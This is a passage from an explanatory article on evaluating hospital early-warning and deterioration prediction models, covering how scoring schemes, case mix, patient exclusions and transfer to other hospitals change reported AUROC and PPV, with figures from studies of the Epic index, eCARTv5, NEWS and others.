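*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* evaluated the Epic index both ways on the same silent run at eight hospitals.

| | Every prediction | Highest score of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Event must follow | within 12 hours | at any later time in the stay |
| Cases | 4,183,737 | 13,918 |
| Share positive | 0.7% | 10.3% |
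| AUROC | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| AUPRC | 0.039 | 0.248 |

The index appears to work better per prediction when judged by AUROC, but better per stay when judged by AUPRC. The AUPRC is six times as high per stay because positive cases are about 15 times as common. Relative to guessing, the per-stay AUPRC is weaker, at 2.4 times the baseline, compared with more than five times per prediction.

Differences in length of stay probably explain little of the drop in AUROC when the model is scored per stay. Patients who deteriorated did so a median of 68 hours after arriving, and the others stayed a median of three days, so the two groups had records of similar length. The longer prediction horizon is a likelier cause. When the researchers extended the horizon for every prediction to 72 hours, the AUROC fell to 0.707, most of the way to the per-stay AUROC.

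In late 2022, Epic began calculating AUROC from every prediction instead of the highest score of each stay, because this better represents what clinicians experience. Its reported mean AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.710. An earlier outside validation, the largest at the time, also found higher AUROCs per stay (0.82 to 0.86) than per prediction (0.77 to 0.78), the reverse of the Midwestern result. There is no standard way to convert one kind of figure into the other.

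*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* has since pooled seven studies of the index and found an AUROC of 0.79, with 97% of the variation between results not due to chance. Different scoring schemes could be one reason, along with different patients and events.

Figures per prediction are also easy to misread as figures per patient. At the threshold that caught half of the positive cases in the Midwestern study, staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find one followed by an event within 12 hours. All 48 could come from one patient who stayed above the threshold for 12 hours.

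### Scoring only when staff look

Scoring a model only when staff would consult it matches how many wards work, but those moments are not a neutral sample. Sherman's group predicted potassium results each time a doctor ordered the test, and the AUROC was 0.738, compared with 0.829 for predictions every 12 hours. The score was lower even though predicting a test that is about to be done ought to be easier. Doctors tend to order an extra test when they suspect a change, so the patients in this group were harder to tell apart. The two figures describe different tasks, so the lower one does not mean the model is worse.

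A model that produces a score only when staff act also cannot draw attention to a patient nobody is thinking about. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, staff had sent no message about the patient in the 12 hours before 28% of deterioration events, so a model that ran only when someone sent a message would have produced no new score in those periods. Routine vital signs carry less of this risk because nurses take them from every patient.

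### Keeping only complete records

Missing data can remove moments from the analysis even when no one has chosen a sampling scheme. In Fang's review, 19 of the 48 studies excluded missing values, and ten did not explain how they handled them.

The choice of which days to include can skew a test set toward very sick patients. In *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Albouq and Aslam (2026) predicted the next day's SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, and kept only the days on which staff had measured all six. Doctors order some of the blood tests only one to three times a week, so the remaining days were mostly ones when staff were closely watching a very sick patient. Of the 4,914 test cases, 2,739 had a score of 11 or more and only 208 scored 5 or less.

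The selection favoured very sick patients, but probably not those about to get worse. Each case needed several complete days in a row, which the researchers say is less likely when a patient's condition is changing fast. The score rose by two or more points in 733 of the remaining cases, and the model caught 19 of these. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but always predicting "no deterioration" would have been slightly more accurate.

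The researchers also blame the rarity of deterioration, but their study does not separate this from the effect of patient selection. The model was trained to predict the score itself, so it tended to forecast a value close to the current one. Testing it on all patients, with missing values estimated, would show how much the selection contributed.

A developer of a ward model who kept only complete records would face the same problem on a larger scale. In the Danish data, each vital sign was missing from more than a third of the six-hourly cases.

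### Matching the scheme to the question

The right scheme depends on who will use the score and when.

| Question | Moments to count |
|---|---|
| An alert has just come in. Will this patient get worse in the next 12 hours? | Every prediction, with a 12-hour horizon |
| Which patients should the next shift watch? | The score at each shift change |
| Which new patients need a senior doctor today? | One score on admission |
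| A nurse has just taken vital signs. Should she call a doctor? | Each set of vital signs |
| How many deteriorating patients did the model flag at any point? | The highest score before the event, with matched stays |
| How early does the model detect a change? | Fixed times before the event, with matched stays, for research only |

*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* describes a hospital score that nurse managers consult at 8 am and 8 pm to find patients at risk over the next 12 hours. To match this schedule, the researchers divided each stay into 12-hour blocks and made one prediction per block.

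A study may need more than one way of sampling and scoring moments, and its results can then seem to conflict. *SepsisLens* (2026) measures accuracy at every time step with a six-hour horizon, but measures lead time from alerts at any point before sepsis. An alert ten hours before sepsis therefore counts as a false alarm in the accuracy figure and as a long warning in the lead-time figure.

When a model alerts staff automatically, counting every prediction comes closest to what they experience, but it overstates interruptions if the software mutes repeat alerts. Lichtner's group set the sepsis model to catch 80% of positive cases, and in Berlin it produced about 13 alarms a day for each patient without sepsis. Muting repeats for four hours after each alarm cut this to about three per patient, or roughly 34 a day in a ten-bed unit where nobody had sepsis.

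## How do different patients change a model's performance?

A model will perform differently on different patients even when the label, prediction horizon and scoring times stay the same. *Case mix* is the make-up of a group by age, illness, severity and type of care. If everyone in a group is about equally ill, a model's AUROC drops even when all its predicted risks are correct, because the patients' risks differ too little to rank them well. AUROC can also drop because the same vital signs carry a different risk in the new group, which makes the model's predictions wrong. Retraining can correct those predictions, but it can't help the model distinguish patients whose inputs look alike.

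### One model on two wards

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of deterioration as 1%, 10% or 40%. The estimate is 1% for most patients on a general ward and 10% for most patients on a cancer ward.

| Predicted risk | General ward: patients | General ward: events | Cancer ward: patients | Cancer ward: events if the risks are right | Cancer ward: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
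| 1% | 700 | 7 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 | 88 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 28 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.87 | | 0.67 | 0.60 |

When a patient who has the event is paired with one who doesn't, the two have the same predicted risk in 57% of pairs on the cancer ward and 17% on the general ward. The model can't rank patients with the same predicted risk, so the larger share of ties alone lowers the AUROC from 0.87 on the general ward to 0.67 on the cancer ward, even though every predicted risk is correct.

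The rest of the fall, from 0.67 to 0.60, comes from inaccurate risk estimates. Patients given a 1% risk deteriorated five times as often as predicted, and those given a 40% risk deteriorated less often than predicted. The predicted and observed totals were both 121 events, so comparing only the totals would miss these errors.

### Telling the two effects apart

The useful number in that table is 0.67, the AUROC to expect from these patients if the model's predicted risks were correct. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed benchmarks of this kind in *External validity of risk models*. Testers can calculate this one without knowing what happened to any patient. They simulate outcomes from each patient's predicted risk, so that a patient at 10% has the event in about one simulation out of ten. They then calculate the model's AUROC against the simulated outcomes, using at least 100 simulations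 per patient to get a stable figure. If the AUROC against the real outcomes is about the same, case mix explains any change from the original result. If it is clearly lower, the model's risks are wrong for these patients.

A companion benchmark comes from refitting the model's weights on the new patients, which gives the best AUROC the same inputs could reach there.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tried both on a model that predicts death within six months of a head injury. It is not a ward model, but the problem is the same. The model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Four of them show how differently similar figures can arise:

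| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected if the model were correct | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model's results look equally disappointing in SLIN and SAP, but refitting would recover 0.05 of AUROC in SAP and nothing in SLIN. The lower AUROC in SLIN reflects patients who were more alike than those in the original trial. SAP's patients were more varied, so the AUROC should have risen. A hospital could most easily miss the problem in HIT I, because the AUROC is slightly better than the original but still well below what was achievable in those patients. In APOE, the inputs predicted death more strongly than the model's coefficients implied.

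The same thing happened in simulated data. When Nieboer's group made the patients more varied and weakened the link between the predictor and the outcome, the two changes cancelled out and the AUROC stayed at 0.92, below the expected 0.96.

*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) extends the comparison from the AUROC to the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate. This is useful on wards, where staff use one threshold and care about one part of the curve.

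The method calculates the expected AUROC from the model's own predicted risks, so the result is too high if the model predicts too many extreme risks. It also can't explain why the risks are wrong. The two hypothetical hospitals had identical patients but sent different ones to the ICU, so their expected AUROCs would be identical. The method would correctly rule out case mix, but a tester might then blame the model for a difference in transfer policy. Scores such as NEWS2 must also be converted to probabilities before anyone can apply the method.

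Before testing a model on a new group of patients, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, train a second model to predict whether a patient belongs to the original group or the new one. If the second model can't distinguish the groups, the new test mostly repeats the old one. They applied this method to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which they tested on three further groups. The second model had an AUROC of 0.56 for one group, barely better than chance, and 0.71 and 0.68 for the others. Good results in the group with the AUROC of 0.56 are therefore little evidence of how the diagnostic model would perform on different patients.

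*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) implies that the AUROC of early-warning models should be especially prone to shift when the patient mix changes. A prognostic model predicts a future event from its causes. When the mix of causes changes, patients with the same causes still have the same risk, so calibration stays stable but AUROC changes. A diagnostic model infers a disease the patient already has from its effects. If the disease becomes more common, the model's calibration changes while its AUROC stays stable. In a review of 1,382 prediction models, AUROC varied more across external validations for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Predicting ward deterioration is mostly prognosis. Detecting sepsis is closer to diagnosis, because the infection is already causing the fever and fast pulse that the model uses.

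### Who the researchers left out

Researchers also change the case mix when they decide whom to include. For example, the general ward above might also include 20 patients dying under palliative care, each with very abnormal vital signs and a predicted risk of 90%. Eighteen of them die on the ward and none goes to the ICU. In this example, the 67 original events were all ICU transfers.

| | Without the 20 patients | With them, label is transfer or death | With them, label is transfer only |
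|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| PPV for alerts at 40% risk or more | 40% | 48% | 33% |

Including 2% more patients can raise the same model's PPV by eight percentage points or lower it by seven. Excluding these patients gives the fairest measure of the alerts staff can act on, as long as the hospital's software also mutes alerts for them.

A model's measured performance also depends on the minimum length of stay required for patients to be included. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Swiss ICU database. Its models use the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the ICU, and it normally excludes stays shorter than 30 hours because a patient who dies at hour 25 was already dying when the model made its prediction. Excluding only stays shorter than 24 hours raised the AUROC of all five models by 0.032 to 0.034. That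 increase was at least three times the gap between the best and worst models, which was at most 0.010 under either rule.

An earlier benchmark on the same Swiss data reported AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.84 to 0.85 for van de Water's group. Applying the earlier benchmark's exclusion rule closed about half of the gap. The other half probably came from the earlier benchmark's extra inputs, mainly data on the drugs patients were receiving.

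Other exclusion rules are easy to overlook. Van de Water's group also dropped stays with more than 12 hours between measurements, which makes the data cleaner but removes the patients staff were monitoring least. Some researchers keep only a patient's first ICU stay. This avoids counting one person several times, but it leaves out returns to the ICU from the ward, which a ward model ought to catch. Counting ICU admissions after operations can matter just as much, as HAVEN's developers found.

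### Dataset, definition or algorithm?

*Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB) is software that runs the same patient selection, data cleaning and training on several public ICU databases. It exists because studies of ICU models usually differ in all of these at once, which makes it unclear whether a better result comes from a better model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six model types, from logistic regression to neural networks.

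| Database | Death in the ICU | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.84–0.85 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Switzerland | 0.84–0.85 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.76–0.81 |
| United States, many hospitals | 0.85–0.86 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Boston | 0.86–0.88 | 0.77–0.91 | 0.77–0.84 |

The type of model made little difference in predicting death, and logistic regression was never more than 0.016 behind the best model. AUPRC varied far more between databases than between models. All six types scored 0.53 to 0.54 in the Amsterdam data and 0.33 to 0.36 in the American multi-hospital data. The difference was mainly because a larger share of the Amsterdam patients died.

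van de Water and colleagues conclude that the dataset, cohort definition and preprocessing often matter more than the type of model, and "often" is the right word. For kidney injury in the American multi-hospital data, logistic regression reached 0.73 and the best neural network 0.91, a bigger gap than any change of database produced for that network. The models predicted kidney injury and sepsis every hour, but death only once per stay. Neural networks, which can follow a sequence of measurements, may have more to gain from the hourly tasks.

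The definition of sepsis had the most erratic effect. On the Boston data, the group trained a neural network and gradient-boosted trees under three published definitions. The neural network's AUROC was 0.79, 0.81 and 0.89, while the trees' was 0.76, 0.72 and 0.62. A paper comparing the two models would therefore report an advantage for the neural network of 0.03 under the first definition and 0.27 under the third.

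Preprocessing mattered most for the simpler methods. Logistic regression and boosted trees ignore the order of measurements over time, so they received running summaries such as the lowest, highest and average value so far. Without these summaries, performance fell by 4% to 19% for logistic regression and 5% to 13% for the trees.

All of this evidence comes from intensive care, where staff measure patients constantly. The choice of patients probably matters at least as much on wards, where staff take vital signs every few hours and many more patients are stable, but YAIB has no ward data to test that.

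### Two million Danish hospital stays

The largest comparison on general hospital patients points the same way. A Danish study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 covered 2,080,765 hospital encounters by 825,200 patients at 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Its researchers compared NEWS with XGB-EWS, a gradient-boosted model that adds laboratory results and medical history to the vital signs. Both had to predict death within 24 hours. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, gives the main results as extra correct identifications of death per 10,000 patients, compared with NEWS:

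| Patients | Gain from XGB-EWS | Loss from dropping blood pressure and temperature from NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| All | at most 1.9 | not given |
| NEWS 0 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 | 60.2 |

An earlier version of the study, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, covers slightly more admissions and also reports AUROCs of 0.932 for XGB-EWS and 0.902 for NEWS. Many papers would present that difference as a clear improvement.

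The small gain per 10,000 is a difference in *net benefit*, which charges a model for its false alarms:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the risk at which staff would want to act. If they would act at 5%, they accept 19 false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of a death found. A model gains 2 if it finds two more deaths with no extra false alarms, or the same deaths with 38 fewer false alarms. The figure of 1.9 can therefore reflect fewer false alarms as well as more deaths found, so it is not a count of deaths that NEWS missed. Across all the encounters it comes to about 395, or roughly five per hospital per year. These figures use the most favourable threshold, and identifying a patient who is likely to die does not necessarily prevent the death.

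The gain is 78.1 among patients who score 7 or more but 1.9 overall, because few patients score that high. Each 1% of the hospital's patients who score in that range adds 0.8 per 10,000 to the overall gain.

Case mix also helps explain why the gain is so large there. Because these patients were selected by their NEWS, their scores fall in a narrow range, which makes NEWS less useful for ranking them, while their age, laboratory results and past illnesses still vary widely. Deaths are also far more common in this group, so there are more to predict. Patients with these scores should already be on continuous monitoring, so the model would mostly help staff decide which of them is in most danger.

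Dropping blood pressure and temperature barely reduces performance among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, but nurses have to measure both to know that a patient belongs in that group. A patient with very low blood pressure would often score 5 or more and fall outside it. Staff might be able to use the previous score to decide what to measure next, but the researchers would need to test that separately. They propose a randomized trial of the shorter score.

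### Treatment that hides the risk

Treatment also distorts comparisons like this, a problem the Danish researchers tried to correct. As in the live test of APPROVE, an alert counts as false if staff treat the patient in time to prevent the event. The more effectively a hospital treats one kind of patient, the lower those patients' risk appears in its records.

The researchers used *propensity score weighting*. In its usual form, a statistical model first estimates each patient's chance of being treated from their record. Untreated patients then get more weight, so that they represent similar patients who were treated. For example, among ten patients with nearly identical records, eight might be treated and survive, while one of the two untreated patients dies. The raw death rate is one in ten. Because the chance of going untreated is 0.2, each untreated patient counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 people,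 and the estimated death rate without treatment is five in ten.

The estimate in this example rests on only two people, which is a weakness of the method. The method also works only if the record contains the reasons for treatment. If the doctor treated eight patients because they looked grey and sweaty, and nobody wrote that down, the two untreated patients were healthier and make poor stand-ins for them. A nurse wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and the correction brings the test closer to that, but the estimates remain uncertain even with two million records.

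### Infection, old age and other groups

**Infection.** *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* tested five points-based scores on 1.5 million stays at 28 US hospitals. NEWS was the best at predicting death in hospital in patients with and without suspected infection. All five scores were worse at predicting ICU transfer or death than death alone, apparently because they were poor at ranking the risk of patients without infection. Those patients go to the ICU for a wider range of reasons, including bleeding and stroke, which may not affect vital signs until late.

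*One Score Fits All?*, a 2026 review of emergency patients, describes a 2022 Danish study in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. The link between vital signs and death differs in these patients, so the same score means a higher risk than it does in younger ones. A model that predicts ICU transfer can instead overestimate risk in older patients, since HAVEN's data showed fewer transfers and cardiac arrests after 80. Adding age and sex to the score can improve predictions of death. In the earlier version of the Danish study, NEWS without blood pressure and temperature had an AUROC of 0.879, and adding age and sex raised it to 0.908, slightly above the full NEWS.

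**COVID-19.** *At-Admission Prediction of Mortality and Pulmonary Embolism in COVID-19 Patients* (2023) notes that there was too little information on how reliable NEWS2 was for these patients, and that some existing scores had underestimated deaths. NEWS2 adds 2 points for supplemental oxygen whatever the dose, so a patient whose need rises from 2 to 15 litres a minute gets no extra points for the increase if the oxygen keeps her saturation steady. The Epic index separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well in the COVID-19 study than at Yale, perhaps partly because patients with the same lung disease are harder to tell apart.

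After surgery, many patients routinely receive oxygen, and a faster pulse can be part of normal recovery. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* describes this as a general risk of universal scores, which can add points for a helpful response to illness or for values that are normal for that patient. The same review cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. That is a good reason not to build a new point score for every specialty. But the evaluation compared scores within each group, so NEWS2 could still be much less accurate in one group than in another.

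**Cancer.** *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (2025) tests the Epic index and the SOFA score in cancer patients just before ICU transfer, reportedly for the first time. Because the study predicts death in the ICU among patients already being transferred there, it doesn't show whether the index can help a ward nurse identify cancer patients who are getting worse. Chemotherapy often causes abnormal blood counts, so a model that uses laboratory results may treat an expected value as a warning sign.

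Comparing AUROCs between racial or ethnic groups is a poor test on its own, because the groups may differ in age and illness and so have different expected AUROCs. A better check is whether patients with the same score deteriorate equally often in each group. They may not, partly because pulse oximeters more often read too high in patients with darker skin. If a patient's true saturation is 93% and the device shows 96%, NEWS2 gives her 0 points instead of 2, and her risk is higher than that of other patients with the same total. An outcome label that relies on the same device, as AIDE's oxygen criterion can, would hide the error, because a patient whose low oxygen the score missed might never count as a positive case.

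## What happens when a model is used at a different hospital?

Another hospital has different patients, and its staff measure different things at different times, record them in different codes and units, and follow different rules about who goes to intensive care. Some models keep most of their accuracy when they are moved, but at least one has done no better than guessing.

### Six scores at seven Yale hospitals

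Edelson and colleagues compared six early-warning scores on 362,926 stays between 2019 and 2023 at seven Yale hospitals: two large academic centers, three community teaching hospitals and two non-teaching hospitals. The outcome was ICU transfer or death on the ward within 24 hours. The researchers scored each stay at one randomly chosen moment and repeated the random selection 100 times.

The scores were matched at two alert thresholds. At the lower threshold, most scores caught about half of the events, as a NEWS of 5 does. At the higher threshold, each score gave about as few false alerts as a NEWS of 7.

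| Score | AUROC | PPV, lower threshold | Stays with an alert, lower threshold | Deteriorating patients caught, lower threshold | Median warning, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 29.5% | 82.2% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% | 0 hours |
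| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 36.3% | 82.6% | 5 hours |

At the lower threshold, eCARTv5 would have alerted on 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS, a reduction of more than a third, and missed only 66 more deteriorating patients.

The median warning times are less informative than they look because the researchers counted each missed event as zero hours of warning. At the higher threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorating patients, so its median was zero. The Epic index missed 46%, so its median of one hour comes from the shortest warnings it gave. At the lower threshold, where all the scores flagged most deteriorating patients, the medians ranged from 20 to 31 hours, and NEWS and the Epic index gave the longest warning.

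The hospital affected AUROC about as much as the choice of score did. All six scores had their highest AUROC at the same hospital, which sent 1.3% of its ward patients to the ICU. Five of the six had their lowest at another hospital, which had the oldest patients and sent 5.5% to the ICU. AUROC was 0.931 at the first hospital and 0.866 at the second for eCARTv5, 0.870 and 0.784 for NEWS, and 0.856 and 0.727 for the Epic index. At the second hospital, even MEWS did slightly better than the Epic index.

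Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, hold a patent that pays royalties on eCART, the score that performed best. Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. The researchers calculated eCARTv5 and the point scores afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, when data can arrive late. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores, so alerts that led to successful treatment counted as false alarms. The results were similar at hospitals with and without alerts to nurses' phones, which suggests that staff seeing the scores made little difference.

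Tests at other hospitals do not settle how NEWS and the Epic index compare. Edelson's group lists three, at the universities of Minnesota, Michigan and Vanderbilt. All three found a lower AUROC for the Epic index than Yale did, but the index appeared to outperform NEWS at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt test counted rapid response calls among its outcomes, and staff may have made some of those calls because they could see the Epic score.

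### eCARTv5 at 21 hospitals

The largest test of eCARTv5 comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent check on the Yale result. Churpek and colleagues trained the model at hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 others in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. One of the three health systems tested was Yale's, so the two studies also share some patients.

| Test | Admissions | eCARTv5 | NEWS |
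|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, system 1 | 246,949 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| Past records, system 2 | 592,504 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Past records, system 3 | 930,008 | 0.807 | 0.744 |
| Past records, all | 1,769,461 | 0.834 | 0.766 |
| Live data, all | 205,946 | 0.828 | 0.767 |

eCARTv5 led NEWS by at least 0.06 in every system, none of which had supplied training data. It was weakest in system 3, where staff recorded breathing rates less often. The highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours is the model's most important input, so gaps there could hurt it. But NEWS uses no trends and was also weakest in system 3, so missing trends can't be the whole explanation.

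The model's overall AUROC was only 0.006 lower on live data than on past records, largely because system 3 supplied 80% of the live admissions but 53% of the earlier ones. Sensitivity fell more. At the higher threshold, the model caught 38.6% of events on past records and 33.7% on live data, while PPV stayed at 14.2%, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces.

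At its lower threshold, eCARTv5 had a PPV of 9.0% at the 21 hospitals, about half the Yale figure, though deterioration was slightly more common there. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted scores. The Yale test used one time point per stay, taken from the Epic index's regular schedule. The larger study counted every eCART score, which gives more weight to sick patients because staff record more about them.

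### When developers test their own models elsewhere

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested PICTURE, their model for predicting ICU transfer or death, at their own referral center and at Hurley Medical Center, a 443-bed community hospital in Flint. In the 2023 study of more than 11,000 stays, PICTURE outperformed the Epic index at both hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. Several of the researchers have filed patents on PICTURE, and a company has an option to license it. The hospitals differ in their patients, care guidelines, deterioration rates and completeness of records, but they are about an hour apart and both use Epic's record system, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the model works elsewhere.

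A Mayo Clinic study had many more patients and much less consistent results. Romero-Brufau, Smunyahirun and colleagues (2025), in *Vital Signs—Only Machine Learning Model for Acute Inpatient Deterioration*, trained gradient-boosted trees on four vital signs, age, sex and the time between measurements. The model predicted rapid response calls and unplanned ICU transfers within 24 hours, and 98% of these events were rapid response calls. The researchers compared the sites at the point where the model caught 73% of events.

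| Site | Ward stays with an event | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, Minnesota | 12.7% | 0.915 | 55% |
| Arizona | 16.6% | 0.863 | 32% |
| Rural hospitals in the Midwest | 6.8% | 0.790 | 13% |
| Florida | 5.5% | 0.831 | 9% |
| All | 10.9% | 0.874 | 30% |

Events were rarer in Florida than in Rochester, but that explains only part of the drop in PPV from 55% to 9%. If an alert had raised the odds of an event by the same factor at both sites, Florida's PPV would have been roughly 33%. Arizona had more events than Rochester and still had a lower PPV.

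All four sites supplied training patients, so this wasn't an external validation. The model might do worse at a hospital that supplied no training data than it did in Florida. The researchers also kept only 17% of the ward stays, because they dropped any stay with more than six hours between measurements. Many ordinary ward patients go that long between checks.

Four of the six researchers work for Respiree, a Singapore company, and the group has filed part of the work with Singapore's patent office. They conclude that the model's positive predictive value was six times that of the Epic index, but that figure comes from Rochester. Across all sites, the model's value was about four times that of the index.

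The best evidence that a model can keep its accuracy at other hospitals comes from the pandemic, although early COVID-19 models did badly. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (2020) tested 22 of them on 411 patients. None had an AUROC above 0.78, which NEWS2 reached for predicting deterioration within a day. Oxygen saturation on arrival alone reached 0.76 for deterioration during the stay.

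Kamran, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Early Identification of Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19 at Risk of Clinical Deterioration*, trained a model called M-CURES on 35,040 Michigan patients who had needed oxygen before the pandemic, and tested it on COVID-19 patients. It predicted whether patients would die or be put on a ventilator, heated high-flow oxygen or drugs to raise blood pressure within the first five days. The AUROC was 0.80 at Michigan and between 0.77 and 0.84 in seven groups of patients from 12 other US medical centers.

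Several choices probably helped the model work at other hospitals. The team cut 2,686 possible inputs to nine. They removed any that clinicians thought might be linked to the outcome only by accident, and any that relied on a score a hospital might not calculate. Each hospital's own analysts, who knew how their records worked, extracted the data and ran the same code. The label also left out the decision to move a patient to the ICU, although it still depended on treatment habits. High-flow oxygen accounted for 30% of the events in one group of patients and 81% in another.

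All 12 centers used Epic, and every patient had the same disease and needed oxygen. One input was whether nurses measured oxygen continuously or now and then, which partly reflects how worried they were. M-CURES's performance might drop more at a hospital with another record system or a different monitoring routine. The AUROC also fell below 0.6 in two groups in the summer of 2020, but those groups had few events at the time, so the drop could be due to chance.

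Developers of other models have repeatedly found that the Epic index does worse than their own.

| Test | Epic index | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Yale, ICU transfer or ward death | 0.81 | eCARTv5, 0.90 |
| San Diego, AIDE-based events | 0.72 | DETERIO, 0.78 |
| Michigan, COVID-19 patients | 0.66 | M-CURES, 0.80 |
| Mayo Clinic, mostly rapid response calls | 0.65 | Vital-signs model, 0.87 |

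In three of the four tests, the rival model had been trained on patients from the test hospitals and on the event being predicted, while the Epic index had been trained on neither. The exception is Yale, so eCARTv5's lead there is the most convincing of the four, despite the researchers' interest in the model. The Epic index's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, a wider spread than most of the gaps between rival models.

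### How often anyone tests elsewhere

Most studies of these models don't test them at another hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

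After allowing for chance, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital. For a model that starts at 0.85, that is about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The change varied widely between models. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 for about half of them and by 0.39 for one, but rose by more than 0.05 for about one in twenty.

These figures have biases in both directions. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers used the one that performed best at the original hospital. Some of its lead will have been luck that would not carry over to a new hospital, which exaggerates the fall in performance. But developers who expect a poor result may not run an external test, which would make the fall look smaller than it is. The reviewers also could not tell how much of the fall came from differences in case mix, because nearly all the studies relied on AUROC.

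The tests also cover few places. Two public American databases, the Boston ICU records and a multi-hospital collection called eICU, appeared in 83% of the externally tested studies and were the only data in 43%. Developing a model on one and testing it on the other tests it at new hospitals, but so many studies use this pair that their results give little evidence of how models perform in other countries. The review covers only intensive care, so the average fall in performance on general wards could be larger or smaller.

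The best-known warning comes from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Hospitals were already using it when an independent evaluation in 2021 found that it performed much worse than expected. Rockenschaub's group cite this as a reason to test models at other hospitals. A likely reason for the poor performance is the model's reliance on doctors' orders, which the later Michigan test revealed. The second version has done better, but at hospitals that had tuned it to their own patients.

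### Measurement habits as a signal

Nurses checked the woman with pneumonia every hour after noon on Tuesday because they were worried about her. A model trained on her ward can use hourly checks as a sign of danger. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients on the ward get hourly checks, and that 20 of those 50 deteriorate, as do 20 of the other 950. An alert for every patient on hourly checks would have a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 40% without using any vital signs. At a hospital where a monitor records every patient every hour, the same rule would flag all 1,000 patients. If 40 of them deteriorated, its PPV would be 4% and its AUROC would be 0.5.

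Real models combine this kind of signal with the patient's condition, so they lose less accuracy. The Mayo model deliberately includes the time between measurements as a "worry factor", and Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that this improved accuracy significantly. For patients who deteriorated, they also trained the model on the last measurements before the event, when nurses may already have been checking often. A quarter of the gaps between measurements were longer than an hour in Rochester, and a quarter were longer than three hours in Arizona. The researchers list this difference among the possible reasons for the uneven results but did not test it separately.

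*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, October 2026) covers deaths in hospital among ICU patients, not ward deterioration. Pike trained three versions of a model on 7,762 patients from the Boston ICU database. The first used mainly the latest value of each measurement. The second added summaries of how the values had changed over 48 hours, and the third added when and how often staff had taken the measurements.

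| Inputs | AUROC, later patients at the same hospital | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and timing of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions everywhere, but the timing of measurements helped only in Boston. When every hospital counted equally, adding timing made predictions slightly worse on average than using trends alone, and it helped at just 48% of the hospitals.

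Using measurement patterns learned in Boston at other hospitals made predictions only slightly worse, because the model also had the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. The loss was larger when records were sparser. In a further test, Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data and then deleted measurements from the test patients' records. Using the timing of measurements improved predictions when nothing was deleted. When three-quarters of the measurements were deleted at random, or the last 12 hours were missing, the models that used timing did worse than those that did not. A ward that records vital signs four times a day could have a similar problem if it adopted a model from a hospital that records them hourly. Random deletion only roughly imitates this situation, because real staff skip the patients who look well.

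### Gaps, codes and treatment rules

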